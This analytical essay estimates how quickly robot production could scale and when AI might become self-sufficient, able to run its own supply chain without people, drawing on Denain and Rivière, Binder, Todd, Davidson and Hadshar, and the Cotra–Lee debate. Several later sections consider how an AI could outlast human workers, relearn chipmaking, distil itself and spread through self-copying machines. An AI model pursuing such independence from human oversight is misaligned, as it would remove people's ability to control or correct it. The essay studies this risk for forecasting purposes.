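A robot that could do most manual jobs would have billions of potential uses, and manufacturers would have almost unlimited money to expand. To see how much that might speed up production, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier emergencies. Before the Second World War, US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year, and during the war it grew 2.8-fold a year. For Soviet tanks, the yearly factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the most comparable cases, the emergency multiplied the yearly growth factor by between 1.4 and 2.2.

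Applied to robots, this would cut the doubling time to between 10 and 16 months for established types such as arms, and to between 5 and 8 months for four-legged robots. At that pace, a surge at the end of 2027 would raise annual output of robot arms to roughly 3 to 8 million by the end of 2030.

The wartime cases could overstate or understate how fast robots could be built. Governments at war can order a car factory to build tanks, a power no robot company has. But the market for a machine that replaces manual workers could be far larger than any army's demand for tanks. Humanoid production is starting from almost nothing, as the US synthetic rubber industry did, and that industry took four years to build even with lavish government funding.

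For humanoids, Denain and Rivière consider the same surge at the end of 2027. They assume that growth slows somewhat before then and that factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year when the surge begins. The historical comparisons alone would give 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, but they lower this estimate after considering factories and parts. They call 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. Much of 2028 would be spent building capacity, leaving only about two years of production at full speed.

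If output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million, factories would build about 4.5 to 7.5 million humanoids from 2028 through 2030, or fewer if production was slow in 2028. A robot that works 140 hours a week at a quarter of human speed replaces roughly one worker. So at the end of 2030 there would still be too few slow humanoids to replace even the tens of millions of people who Cotra guesses sustain today's AI systems. If output then doubled every year and few robots wore out, there would be enough by about the end of 2032, and a billion by 2037 or 2038.

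The shortage would therefore last about five years for AI's own supply chain, and roughly ten for physical work in general. It would be shorter if the robots were faster, or if robotic arms and specialized machines did most of the jobs. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion and that robots don't help to build robots. Both assumptions probably make their later figures too low.

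### Factories and gearboxes

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could be ready in six to nine months with unlimited funding, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, but a company could refit an existing car plant in six to ten months.

Ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that this would take 40,000 workers to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These estimates are uncertain because they assume that a factory owned by Agility, the maker of Digit, will eventually produce about 6,000 humanoids a year, up from between 150 and 500 now. Agility also plans to employ 500 people there, and at that ratio the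 20 plants would need nearly 800,000. Even that would be a small workforce for an industry whose robots could replace many millions of workers.

The supply of parts limits production more than buildings do. The table lists how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could supply if humanoid makers got all of it.

| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that carry weight | 500,000 |
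| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and other tight spaces | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that robots would hardly affect the market. The supply of reducers, the gearboxes used in robot joints, limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, or 30 times the 2025 output. Production of four-legged robots could reach 750,000 a year. Putting a humanoid's arms on a wheeled base would save many of the planetary reducers, but the arms would still need the other two kinds of reducer, so wheels might raise the limit less than expected.

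Reducer makers can expand production. Reducers must be precise to a few thousandths of a millimeter, but they are far easier to make than chips and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a surge in demand could multiply it by 10 to 30, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. But even 5 million is more than any row of the table allows, so the makers of sensors, screws and motors would have to expand at the same time.

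Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a much more optimistic estimate, based on the weight of the cars made each year. Factories make about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, and a humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted car factories could produce half that weight in robots, they would make close to a billion a year, and they might reach that rate in under five years. But a gearbox is much harder to make than a car door of the same weight. At six planetary reducers per robot, a billion humanoids would need 6 billion, and the world makes about 3 million.

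One of Todd's readers, who thinks the scale-up would take 20 years, similarly objected that cars tolerate fairly loose assembly, whereas a machine with many precise joints also needs testing and calibration. In the online discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, a commenter suggested that converting a car factory to make robots may be a bigger step than the wartime switch from cars to aircraft. Todd says the process could take much longer if car factories prove unsuitable.

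### What dexterous hands would do to these numbers

The 500,000 limit is calculated for a fairly basic humanoid without very dexterous hands, which uses about 22 reducers: six planetary, four cycloidal and 12 strain wave. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. Denain and Rivière warn that if much of the industry copied this, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

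If the number of reducers per robot tripled to 66 and the 44 extra were all strain wave reducers, each robot would need 56 strain wave reducers. The world makes about 12 million of these a year, enough for about 214,000 robots. If reducer supply grew as before, the plausible range for 2030 would fall from 5–10 million humanoids a year to about 2–4 million, and the clearly achievable range from 1.5–3 million to roughly 0.6–1.3 million. If all 100 hand joints needed a strain wave reducer, current supply would be enough for about 107,000 robots.

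The real limit could be even lower, because finger reducers are much smaller than the ones factories make now, and existing production lines may not be able to switch to making them.

But most robots may not need such hands. Denain and Rivière expect the first big markets to be warehouses and light manufacturing, where simple grippers are often good enough. If only one humanoid in ten had the full 100 hand joints, the average robot would need 22 strain wave reducers, and current supply would be enough for 545,000 robots. The overall limit would stay at 500,000, because the planetary and cycloidal reducers would run out first. This mix would suit Binder's plan well, since he wants humanlike bodies mainly for installation and repair, but it would fit less well with RethinkX's forecast, in which humanoids do nearly everything.

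### How soon a robot pays for itself

Companies will order robots faster if the robots pay for themselves quickly. Binder considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor costing $30 an hour. It would recover its cost in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Real robots are slower and need rest and repairs. Let C be the price, h the hours worked per day, s the speed compared with a person, w the hourly wage and M the yearly cost of upkeep. The payback time in years is

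$$T = \frac{C}{365\,h\,s\,w - M}$$

Todd assumes that maintenance costs a third of a robot's price each year, or $10,000 here. Electricity costs too little to matter. The 12-hour day in the last row is for a walking robot that spends as long charging as working.

| $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labor | Payback time |
|---|---|
| Human speed, 24 hours a day, no upkeep | 6 weeks |
| Human speed, 20 hours a day, with upkeep | 7.5 weeks |
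| A quarter of human speed, 24 hours a day, no upkeep | 5.5 months |
| A quarter of human speed, 20 hours a day, with upkeep | 8 months |
| A quarter of human speed, 12 hours a day, with upkeep | 16 months |

Even the last robot would be a good investment if it lasted three years, as Todd assumes. But a $100,000 robot with the same speed and hours would never pay for itself, because it would do about $32,900 of work a year and need $33,300 of maintenance. Todd also estimated that running the AI could cost as much as $10 an hour at first, which is more than the $7.50 of work a slow robot does in an hour. He expects that cost to fall about threefold each year.

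The six-week figure also wouldn't hold during a shortage, because a robot that does over $260,000 of work a year would sell for far more than $30,000 until factories caught up. High prices would fund new factories, but they would also direct the first robots to the most valuable jobs, which may not include repairing pumps for a small supplier.

### From payback to doubling time

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply with a similar calculation in an appendix to their Forethought essay. They imagine humanoids that can do every physical job and build more humanoids without human help. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume a robot would work three times as many hours and do twice as much per hour, so its labor would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

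But the number of robots couldn't double that quickly, because a robot's price includes only a small share of the factory's cost. If a company normally spreads that cost over ten years and the number of robots has to double in one, that part of the price goes up tenfold. Companies would also have to build factories in weeks instead of a year or two, which would be enormously expensive if it were possible at all.

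Both problems ease if the doubling takes longer. Over two years, the factory's share of the price rises only fivefold, and each robot has nearly five times as long to earn back its price. (Davidson and Hadshar say six times, but 24 months is 4.8 times five months. The conclusion still holds, since the factory is only part of the cost.) Davidson and Hadshar therefore estimate a doubling time of between one and two years. They then suppose that half of a robot's cost is currently human thinking, such as design and management. If AI made that nearly free, the doubling time would be about a year or less.

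Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on a second method. Each year, US manufacturers produce goods worth about half the value of their buildings and machines, so manufacturing could replicate its own equipment in about two years. Running factories day and night under better management might reduce that to a year or less. They conclude more cautiously that the first doubling times would likely be "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

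The initial payback estimate of five months, before any adjustments, depends heavily on the assumption that the robot is twice as productive per hour as a person. If it worked at a quarter of human speed, the unadjusted payback time would be 40 months.

Readers of Forethought's essay raised opposing objections. One thought it badly underrated what a superintelligent AI could build. Another complained that it neglected energy and raw materials, and said their prices would jump once robot factories increased demand.

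### Binder's growth model

Binder's input-output model addresses part of that complaint by counting the materials and energy each industry needs. It calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if robots and computing replaced workers and people consumed nothing.

A single made-up industry shows the idea. It has $100 billion of buildings and machines and makes $100 billion of goods a year. It uses up $34 billion of those goods as materials and parts, and another $10 billion replaces worn-out equipment. The remaining $56 billion becomes new buildings and machines, so the industry grows at a rate of 0.56 a year. If new equipment starts work at once, the doubling time is

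$$T_2 = \frac{\ln 2}{g} = \frac{0.693}{0.56} \approx 1.2 \text{ years}$$

Binder gets the same rate for the US economy when he does this for 398 industries at once. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also tests how much the result depends on the cost of replacing workers.

| Cost of replacing workers | Doubling time with today's working hours | Doubling time with plants running around the clock |
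|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| $30,000 per robot, plus computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Ten times as much for both | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |

Adding construction delays and more expensive mining and energy raises the figure from 0.9 years to 1.2. If people also consume a sizable share of the output, it rises to about 2.2.

These speeds apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery, so the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to shift the mix. Machinery and metals could double within months. Electricity, which Binder uses as a rough measure of the whole economy, would take about four years to double the first time and about two more to double again. The robot population would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach the hundreds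 of millions by the eighth if factories ran around the clock.

Binder finds his figures broadly consistent with Epoch AI's, allowing for a delay while the first robot factories start up. But his calculation can't confirm that the early years are realistic, because it divides the economy into 71 broad industries and wouldn't show a shortage of a single small part, such as reducers. Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to the first three years, and Binder's is more useful after suppliers have had time to expand.

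### How much cheap humanoids would matter

In Binder's model, cutting the cost of robots and computing from his central estimate to zero would shorten the doubling time by only about a month, because the machines, metals and buildings that the robots work with cost far more than the robots. Whether a humanoid costs $30,000 or Tesla's reported target of $20,000 would therefore make very little difference to growth.

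High robot costs would slow growth more than Binder suggests. He writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips "would not impact the growth rate significantly", but in his own table it raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. Both rates would be astonishing by historical standards, but over ten years output would grow about 270-fold with the cheaper machines and about 27-fold with the expensive ones.

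Slower robots make the same work more expensive. If a $30,000 humanoid works at a quarter of human speed, a factory needs four of them, at $120,000, to do the work Binder assigns to one. The doubling time would then fall between his two estimates. Robots could therefore be fairly slow or expensive and still pass the growth test, provided they can do the work.

Cheap robots could become more important as factories changed their methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of today's wage, so companies would have less reason to buy expensive labor-saving equipment. In his example, a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers and relatively few machines could be a better bargain than a 2017 mill with five workers and many more machines. He thinks the economy could double in four to eight months with this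 and other changes, such as leaving out offices and building equipment to last only a few years.

An economy like that would need more robots per ton of steel, and many would be doing jobs designed for human hands. This would favor humanoids, at least until engineers adapted the old methods to robots with other body shapes. It also conflicts with Drexler's expectation that better AI would lead factories to use more specialized machines.

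### Possible growth and likely growth

Grilo's criticism that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible, but not how likely it is, applies to the growth rates as well as the robots. Binder's model assumes full automation and calculates the fastest growth that current production methods allow. It can't predict when robots will be able to do all the work, whether investors will put most of their output back into factories, or whether governments will let them. Epoch AI's scenario is also conditional, because the surge at the end of 2027 is an assumption about demand, not a forecast.

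Binder responds to some of this by arguing that a country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer than its neighbors within a few years, so at least one country would probably allow them. He also thinks a few years of slow adoption would matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. These arguments are reasonable, but they are about politics and competition, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for them.

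Many economists expect much slower growth. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces the disagreement to "weak links", the tasks that limit production no matter how much everything else improves. The economists Jones and Tonetti base this argument on the history of automation. In the model Coey describes, AI raises output by only 4 percent by 2040, and a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100.

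Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but their machines had kept improving, about 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If robots follow the same pattern, making them cheaper at jobs they already do will add much less to growth than teaching them new ones. A $100,000 humanoid that could repair most of a power station might do far more to ease the physical-labor bottleneck than a $10,000 one that can only sort packages.

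In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replies that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. He accepts that this prediction may be right, but calls it a claim about technology rather than economics.

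## Whether AI could keep itself running, and when

Even with tens of millions of durable humanoids that it could control well, AI would not pass the self-sufficiency test unless its whole supply chain could run without people, including the factories that make the humanoids. Some of those industries already have most of the machines they would need and mainly lack robots that can repair them. Chipmaking has a further problem, because even robots with perfect hands might lack the knowledge to do the work.

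### What people still do in the supply chain

*Goldman Sachs says America's energy sector will need 500,000 more workers* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that the US energy sector employed about 8.5 million people in 2024. The bank expects the power and grid industry to need the additional 500,000 by 2030. Many of the jobs take three to four years to learn, so someone who starts in 2027 may not finish until 2031. About 45,000 people entered energy apprenticeships in 2024, and closing the gap would take 65,000 a year. So a shortage of trained people is already slowing the growth of the power supply that AI depends on.

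China is trying to fill some of these jobs with robots. Burleigh reports that its State Grid Corporation has a $1 billion program to obtain about 8,500 robots for inspecting and maintaining the grid, or roughly $118,000 per robot if the whole budget is spent on robots. Humanoids have also taken over inspections at a power facility in Guangzhou, though inspection mostly requires sensors and a way to move them, so it doesn't need a humanoid. The lack of a humanlike body probably does keep robots from doing repairs, at least in older plants full of ladders and hatches.

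Mining suits specialized machines better. Binder notes in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that producing a tonne of copper means processing about 200 tonnes of rock, so much of the work is digging, hauling and crushing. Self-driving haul trucks are increasingly common. But trucks and crushers break down, and Lee wants someone at the mine in Chile on the grounds that machines will always leave some small part of the work undone. A repair robot could fill that role, provided it could also repair other repair robots.

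Automation is further along in transport. Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten US cities and have covered hundreds of millions of kilometers, and automated cranes stack shipping containers with no operator in the cab, according to the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Epoch AI reports that small wheeled robots deliver food in several cities. People are still needed mainly at the start and end of a trip. Lee expects a person to unload the cargo when a self-driving truck arrives. Specialized machines can unload ordinary boxes, but a replacement pump for a remote power station may not come in a box, so general-purpose robots would be most useful for awkward loads.

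Denain and Rivière think that most jobs in a humanoid factory don't require advanced skills, and that workers could train during the year or so it takes to build the plant. If people can learn the work that quickly, a capable AI probably can too. Wiring may be a bigger obstacle, because humanoids are full of floppy cables, which machines still struggle to assemble. Robots would have to become good enough to wire each other, or engineers would have to design robots with fewer loose cables.

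Reducers take more know-how, but newcomers have acquired it. Japanese companies long led the market, and Chinese manufacturers are now disrupting it. Denain and Rivière attribute part of the Chinese manufacturers' success to geography, since suppliers, robot makers and customers work in the same industrial clusters and can try out changes quickly. Eleven forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus expect Chinese companies to ship about 67 percent of the world's high-precision reducers by the end of 2030. This suggests that AI might also be able to acquire the know-how, though Chinese companies can hire experienced engineers, which an AI could not do if its human workers had all died.

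### What chip workers know

Knowledge matters most in chipmaking. Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories. People still work there partly because the machines sometimes need fixing, including at night, and repairing them requires very specific knowledge.

Lee guesses that it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if all their workers vanished, because the workers have tacit knowledge that hasn't been written down. Lee thinks other industries have the same problem.

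If he is right, better robots wouldn't be enough, because a humanoid could be physically able to operate every control in the factory without knowing the right settings.

The first of Cotra's two replies is that companies will already have trained AI on these jobs for profit, perhaps with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from a score. Lee wasn't sure the profits would be so large. A chipmaker would save the wages of thousands of workers, but the factory might not run much faster without them. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and she expects the shortage to get worse. Clara Collier, the moderator, added that whenever Americans discuss bringing chipmaking home, they bring up the lack of trained workers.

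Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he wondered whether the shortage was of physical labor or of the Taiwanese experts' knowledge, which is hard to record. He said he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

His doubt partly supports Cotra's first reply. If unwritten knowledge is what keeps chipmakers from expanding, an AI system that learned it would be very valuable to them. They might hesitate to let another company's AI learn their secrets, but they could train their own. The reply is weaker for rare problems. A fault that appears once every five years gives an AI very little to train on, and a company can call the one engineer who remembers it. Companies might automate chipmaking well enough to build many more factories and still depend on such engineers.

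Cotra's second reply, that a capable enough AI could work things out by trial and error, addresses the rare problems. Binder adds in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that once one AI has learned a skill, the skill can be copied to as many machines as necessary. He also doubts that text and video leave out as much know-how as the objection assumes.

This reply relies on learning on the job and flexible long-term memory, which Cotra herself listed in January 2026 among the things AI agents did worse than people. Even an AI that learned very well would have to wait for its experiments to finish. If a batch of silicon wafers took two months to pass through a factory, an AI could test many settings at once, but it could run only six successive rounds a year, each building on the last.

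AI might have time for quite a few rounds, because losing the ability to make chips wouldn't shut down the ones already running. Suppose a fixed share of those chips failed each year and none were replaced.

| Share of chips failing each year | Still working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |

These failure rates are invented, but they show why it matters whether relearning takes five years or several decades. Cotra points out that AI systems could make up for some of the loss by distilling themselves into smaller models, so that more copies could run on the same hardware. If the power stayed on and chips failed slowly, an AI could probably survive a long gap in production. If chips failed quickly and relearning took Lee's "decades," it might not have enough computing power left to restart a factory.

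### How many people AI depends on now

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, but nobody seems to have checked this. Coefficient Giving lists the components of the "AI self-sufficiency stack" as an open question. It says that there is good technical research on robotics, but that work on what that research means for self-sufficiency and other large risks is "almost entirely absent".

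The number also depends on which workers are counted. The 8.5 million US energy workers mostly serve homes, vehicles and ordinary businesses. If AI used 2 percent of the energy they supply, its proportional share would be 170,000 workers. But 170,000 people picked at random couldn't run 2 percent of every power station, gas field and transmission line. AI would therefore need more than 170,000 of these workers, but far fewer than 8.5 million.

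Cotra reverses the question and asks how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. That is closer to what the self-sufficiency test needs, but it is hard to answer for suppliers several steps up the supply chain. Human workers also need food, housing and doctors, so AI indirectly depends on the farmers who feed a mine's workers until robots run the mine. The number of people AI depends on could therefore fall by more than the number of jobs robots take over.

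As a useful first step, Cotra suggests finding out what share of the physical work at TSMC and in power production is now done by people rather than machines. This would be a much smaller task than mapping the world economy, and repeating it every year would show whether the human share was shrinking.

### Energy as the tightest limit on growth

Energy also limits a machine economy, even one with enough robots to do all the work. Building power stations, solar panels and transmission lines uses energy, so new energy supply has to produce as much as its construction used before it can support anything else.

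Binder measures this with a payback time for each sector. It is the time the sector's buildings and machines take to produce enough output to replace themselves, including everything the sector uses indirectly. If steelmaking needs machines and the machines contain steel, that steel counts. A sector with a payback time of T years can't grow faster than

$$g \le \frac{1}{T}$$

and since every other sector depends on energy, a slow payback there holds back the whole economy. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these results for an economy in which robots and computers replace workers and factories run around the clock.

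| Sector | Payback time with today's energy | Payback time with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Energy is the most tightly limited sector in both cases. With today's fuels, electricity takes only a day longer to pay back than machine tools. With solar power it takes about 20 times as long, because a solar farm needs most of its equipment at the start and returns the investment slowly.

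Binder's maximum growth rate for the whole economy falls from 1.15 a year with today's energy to 0.48 with solar, which lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 17. He still favors solar for sustained growth, because burning fossil fuels on that scale would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before the fuel ran out. If energy were free, the economy could double in about five and a half months, so energy isn't the only limit on growth.

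Binder then asks how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy used to make it if engineers designed it for that purpose. Today's panels last about 25 years, and much of their material protects them from the weather. Binder designs everything to last one year. His panels are thin plastic films that a machine unrolls on the ground and staples down. The complete system, including batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometer transmission line, would generate the energy used to make it in about 10 days.

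That figure leaves out the factories that make the panels and cables. In a fast-growing economy, most factories are new and haven't had long to work off the energy it took to build them. The faster the growth, the larger this cost becomes for each panel. At the maximum growth rate,

$$g\,(T_0 + gK) = 1$$

where T₀ is the 10.4-day payback without factories and K, which Binder estimates at 154 square days, measures the energy tied up in the factories. Solving for g gives about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to build the factories raises it to 16.

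These estimates are for a system that nobody has built. The solar cells aren't yet in large-scale production, and researchers have shown that a catalyst in the batteries works for hundreds of hours, but not for a year. At about 100 terawatts, between four and eight times current world power use, the panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and cesium. Binder suggests getting iodine from seawater and designing cells without cesium. Cotra says a self-sufficient AI would have to keep making substitutions like these.

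Binder's broader claim, that no law of physics forces energy production to double as slowly as it does now, is more convincing than the exact number of days. If energy production doubled faster, he thinks robots and chips could become the tighter limit, because their supply chains are longer and their factories more complicated. The 10-day payback for computing in the table doesn't rule this out, because it measures how much equipment the sector needs, on the assumption that somebody knows how to run it.

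The design that grows fastest would also be bad for surviving a crisis. If replacement stopped, an economy using ordinary panels with a 25-year life and evenly spread ages would lose about 4 percent of them a year, while one that relied on Binder's film would lose all its power within about a year. An AI that might have to spend a decade relearning how to make chips would be much safer with the heavier, ordinary panels.

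### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Her test is whether the machines could keep going for centuries if a plague killed everyone in early 2036. Lee thinks self-sufficient AI is plausible in 20 years at the earliest, and gives it less than a 10 percent chance by then. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

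Cotra and Lee disagree more about what AI would need besides intelligence than about how intelligent it will be. Cotra thinks the main problem with today's robots is poor control, so smarter AI would fix much of it. Lee doubts that engineers will soon match the human body's touch and durability.

Lee thinks it would then take another 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are affordable and easy to repair. He bases this partly on Starship, a company whose small robots deliver food along sidewalks. Six years before his conversation with Cotra, he saw them bringing students lunch at George Mason University. The robots were simple boxes on wheels that traveled at four miles an hour, and they worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't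 everywhere.

He can't say exactly why. The hardware didn't need a breakthrough, so he suspects a mixture of engineering to make the robots more reliable, human labor to maintain them, and thin profit margins.

If Starship's main problem was low profits, its example is weak evidence of how quickly a chipmaker with billions of dollars of orders waiting could expand. But many of a chip factory's small suppliers may be more like Starship than TSMC. Cotra responds that AI companies could take over suppliers that were slow to automate, though there would be many of them.

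Waymo, Lee's other precedent, has faced two separate delays. A decade ago its software handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent, which meant cutting failures a hundredfold. The software now works, but the company still needs years to build enough vehicles and get permission to use them.

Cotra regards the first delay as a problem of intelligence, which suggests that better AI would shorten it. She also doubts that rules and habits would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready, because the industry is lightly regulated and eager to adopt new tools. Her argument is reasonable for data centers and perhaps chip factories, but less convincing for power stations and mines, which are much more heavily regulated and make people living nearby nervous.

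Scaling up production explains less of the gap than it first seems to. If humanoid output followed Denain and Rivière's scenario for a surge in demand and then doubled every year, there would be about 100 million humanoids six or seven years after the surge began and a billion after about ten. That is only somewhat faster than Lee's range. His median of 50 years therefore implies that a good enough prototype is still 30 or 40 years away, or that robots will remain unable to do the last few tasks for decades after they become common. Either is possible, but robots have improved so much in the past year that 30 years seems a long time to wait for the prototype.

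Cotra's date has a different weakness. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she describes how AI might first take over AI research. She expects AI to reach what she calls "adequacy" at this research within a couple of years, if it hasn't already, "parity" a couple of years later, and "supremacy", where people only slow the work down, within another year. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

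The steps in AI research take about five years in total, which leaves roughly five more before early 2036. Building enough humanoids to replace tens of millions of people also takes about five years in the surge scenario. Cotra's date therefore fits these estimates, but with very little slack. Production could start from a larger base by 2031, and a small AI population might need far fewer robots, but a three-year delay caused by finger joints or chip factories would make her date wrong. She says the forecast depends on companies automating physical work at the same time as software, and on a big increase in AI's general intelligence.

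The two forecasts also differ on unwritten knowledge. Cotra counts it among the things a fast learner would pick up during those ten years, while Lee thinks it could add decades beyond the time needed for robots.

### Very small machines

Cotra thinks AI might be able to keep itself running without humanoids. In her conversation with Lee, she describes superintelligent systems that direct people and robots in biology laboratories and eventually create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her original essay, she imagines AI running inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which would reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. AI that could do this might never need humanoids for physical jobs such as climbing telephone poles.

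Lee says a smart enough AI would probably find a way to keep itself running without human labor, but that this might take a new kind of technology and decades of development. The two sides disagree about how quickly an AI much smarter than any person could make radical discoveries, and neither has much evidence.

Biology shows that self-copying machines can multiply quickly. The fastest algae and related bacteria double every couple of hours. But Binder points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that these organisms can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or send energy over long distances. Artificial machines might do better, but if they had to store power overnight and send it across a country, their energy supply would still take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

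These limits affect how fast such machines could spread and don't help predict when anyone could design one. To sustain AI, the machines would also have to make computers or become computers, because copying themselves every few hours would not replace the chip manufacturing that companies such as TSMC do.

### Signs that would change the forecasts

The shape robots take affects both when AI could become self-sufficient and what evidence would support an earlier date. Only Cotra and Lee give dates. The other effects in the table follow from each proponent's arguments about robots and production.

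| View of robot shape | Effect on the date | Sign to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids do nearly everything (RethinkX) | Depends on how fast humanoids get cheap and skilled, which RethinkX expects by the 2040s | Tasks per hour per dollar |
| Only humanoids can do the last few percent (Lee) | Late, because specialized machines don't remove the last workers | Number, cost and repairability of humanoids |
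| Specialized machines do most work (Drexler) | Growth can come early, but self-sufficiency waits for robots that install and repair | Human hours per machine installed or repaired |
| A mix of bodies under AI control (Binder) | Several years of building after AGI, or less if many robots already exist | Robots that repair equipment outside demonstrations |
| General-purpose robots of any shape (Cotra) | More likely than not by early 2036 | Number of people the AI supply chain needs |

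In one scenario Binder describes, AGI doesn't arrive until 2036. By then, millions of robots could already be working in much more automated factories, and an industrial takeoff could be very fast. But he also guesses that engineers who had to automate everything today would fail at a few percent of tasks. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he says that plugging in cables in the dark may be one of the last physical jobs people do better than machines. If so, his view implies that growth could be very fast well before AI is self-sufficient.

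Cotra would also like to see a graph of how quickly robot hands are improving, and to know whether somebody could build a great hand today for $100 million. If so, manufacturers mainly have to bring down the cost, as they did with solar panels; otherwise, they still need an invention. She said she would move her date later if general-purpose robotics made no progress at all, but Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence have both made considerable progress in 2026.

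The number of humanoids, Lee's main sign, has risen quickly this year. But he also cares about cost and repairs, and a robot that greets visitors at a theme park provides little evidence about either.

Self-sufficiency will be hard to observe. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people help occasionally, and nobody knows whether those people are replaceable. Companies will have little reason to find out, since a factory that could only just run without its staff would be far more productive with them. The most direct evidence would come from tests at single sites. The owner of a mine or power plant could keep everyone out and see how many months it ran before somebody had to go in. Even many such tests would miss problems that appear only when suppliers lose their workers too.

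In April 2026, Epoch AI and Metaculus released forecasting questions on robotics, some of which cover steps toward AI keeping itself running. In early December, 16 forecasters on Metaculus estimated that general-purpose robots would be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. Another 31 gave an 80 percent chance that a company or government would launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031. A project that size could cause the surge in demand that Denain and Rivière imagine, though probably after the end of 2027.

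As of June, the 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* estimated August 2030. Robots would first have to learn to handle flexible cables inside a cramped case, which they still could not do in February. In July, 112 Metaculus forecasters gave a 74 percent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030.

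These dates fit Cotra's forecast better than Lee's, but very few people answered the house and computer questions. A robot could also build one house or one computer without being cheap, durable or easy to repair, which are the qualities Lee considers hardest to achieve. And a robot crew that built a house would still use lumber, wiring and spare parts from industries that rely on human workers.
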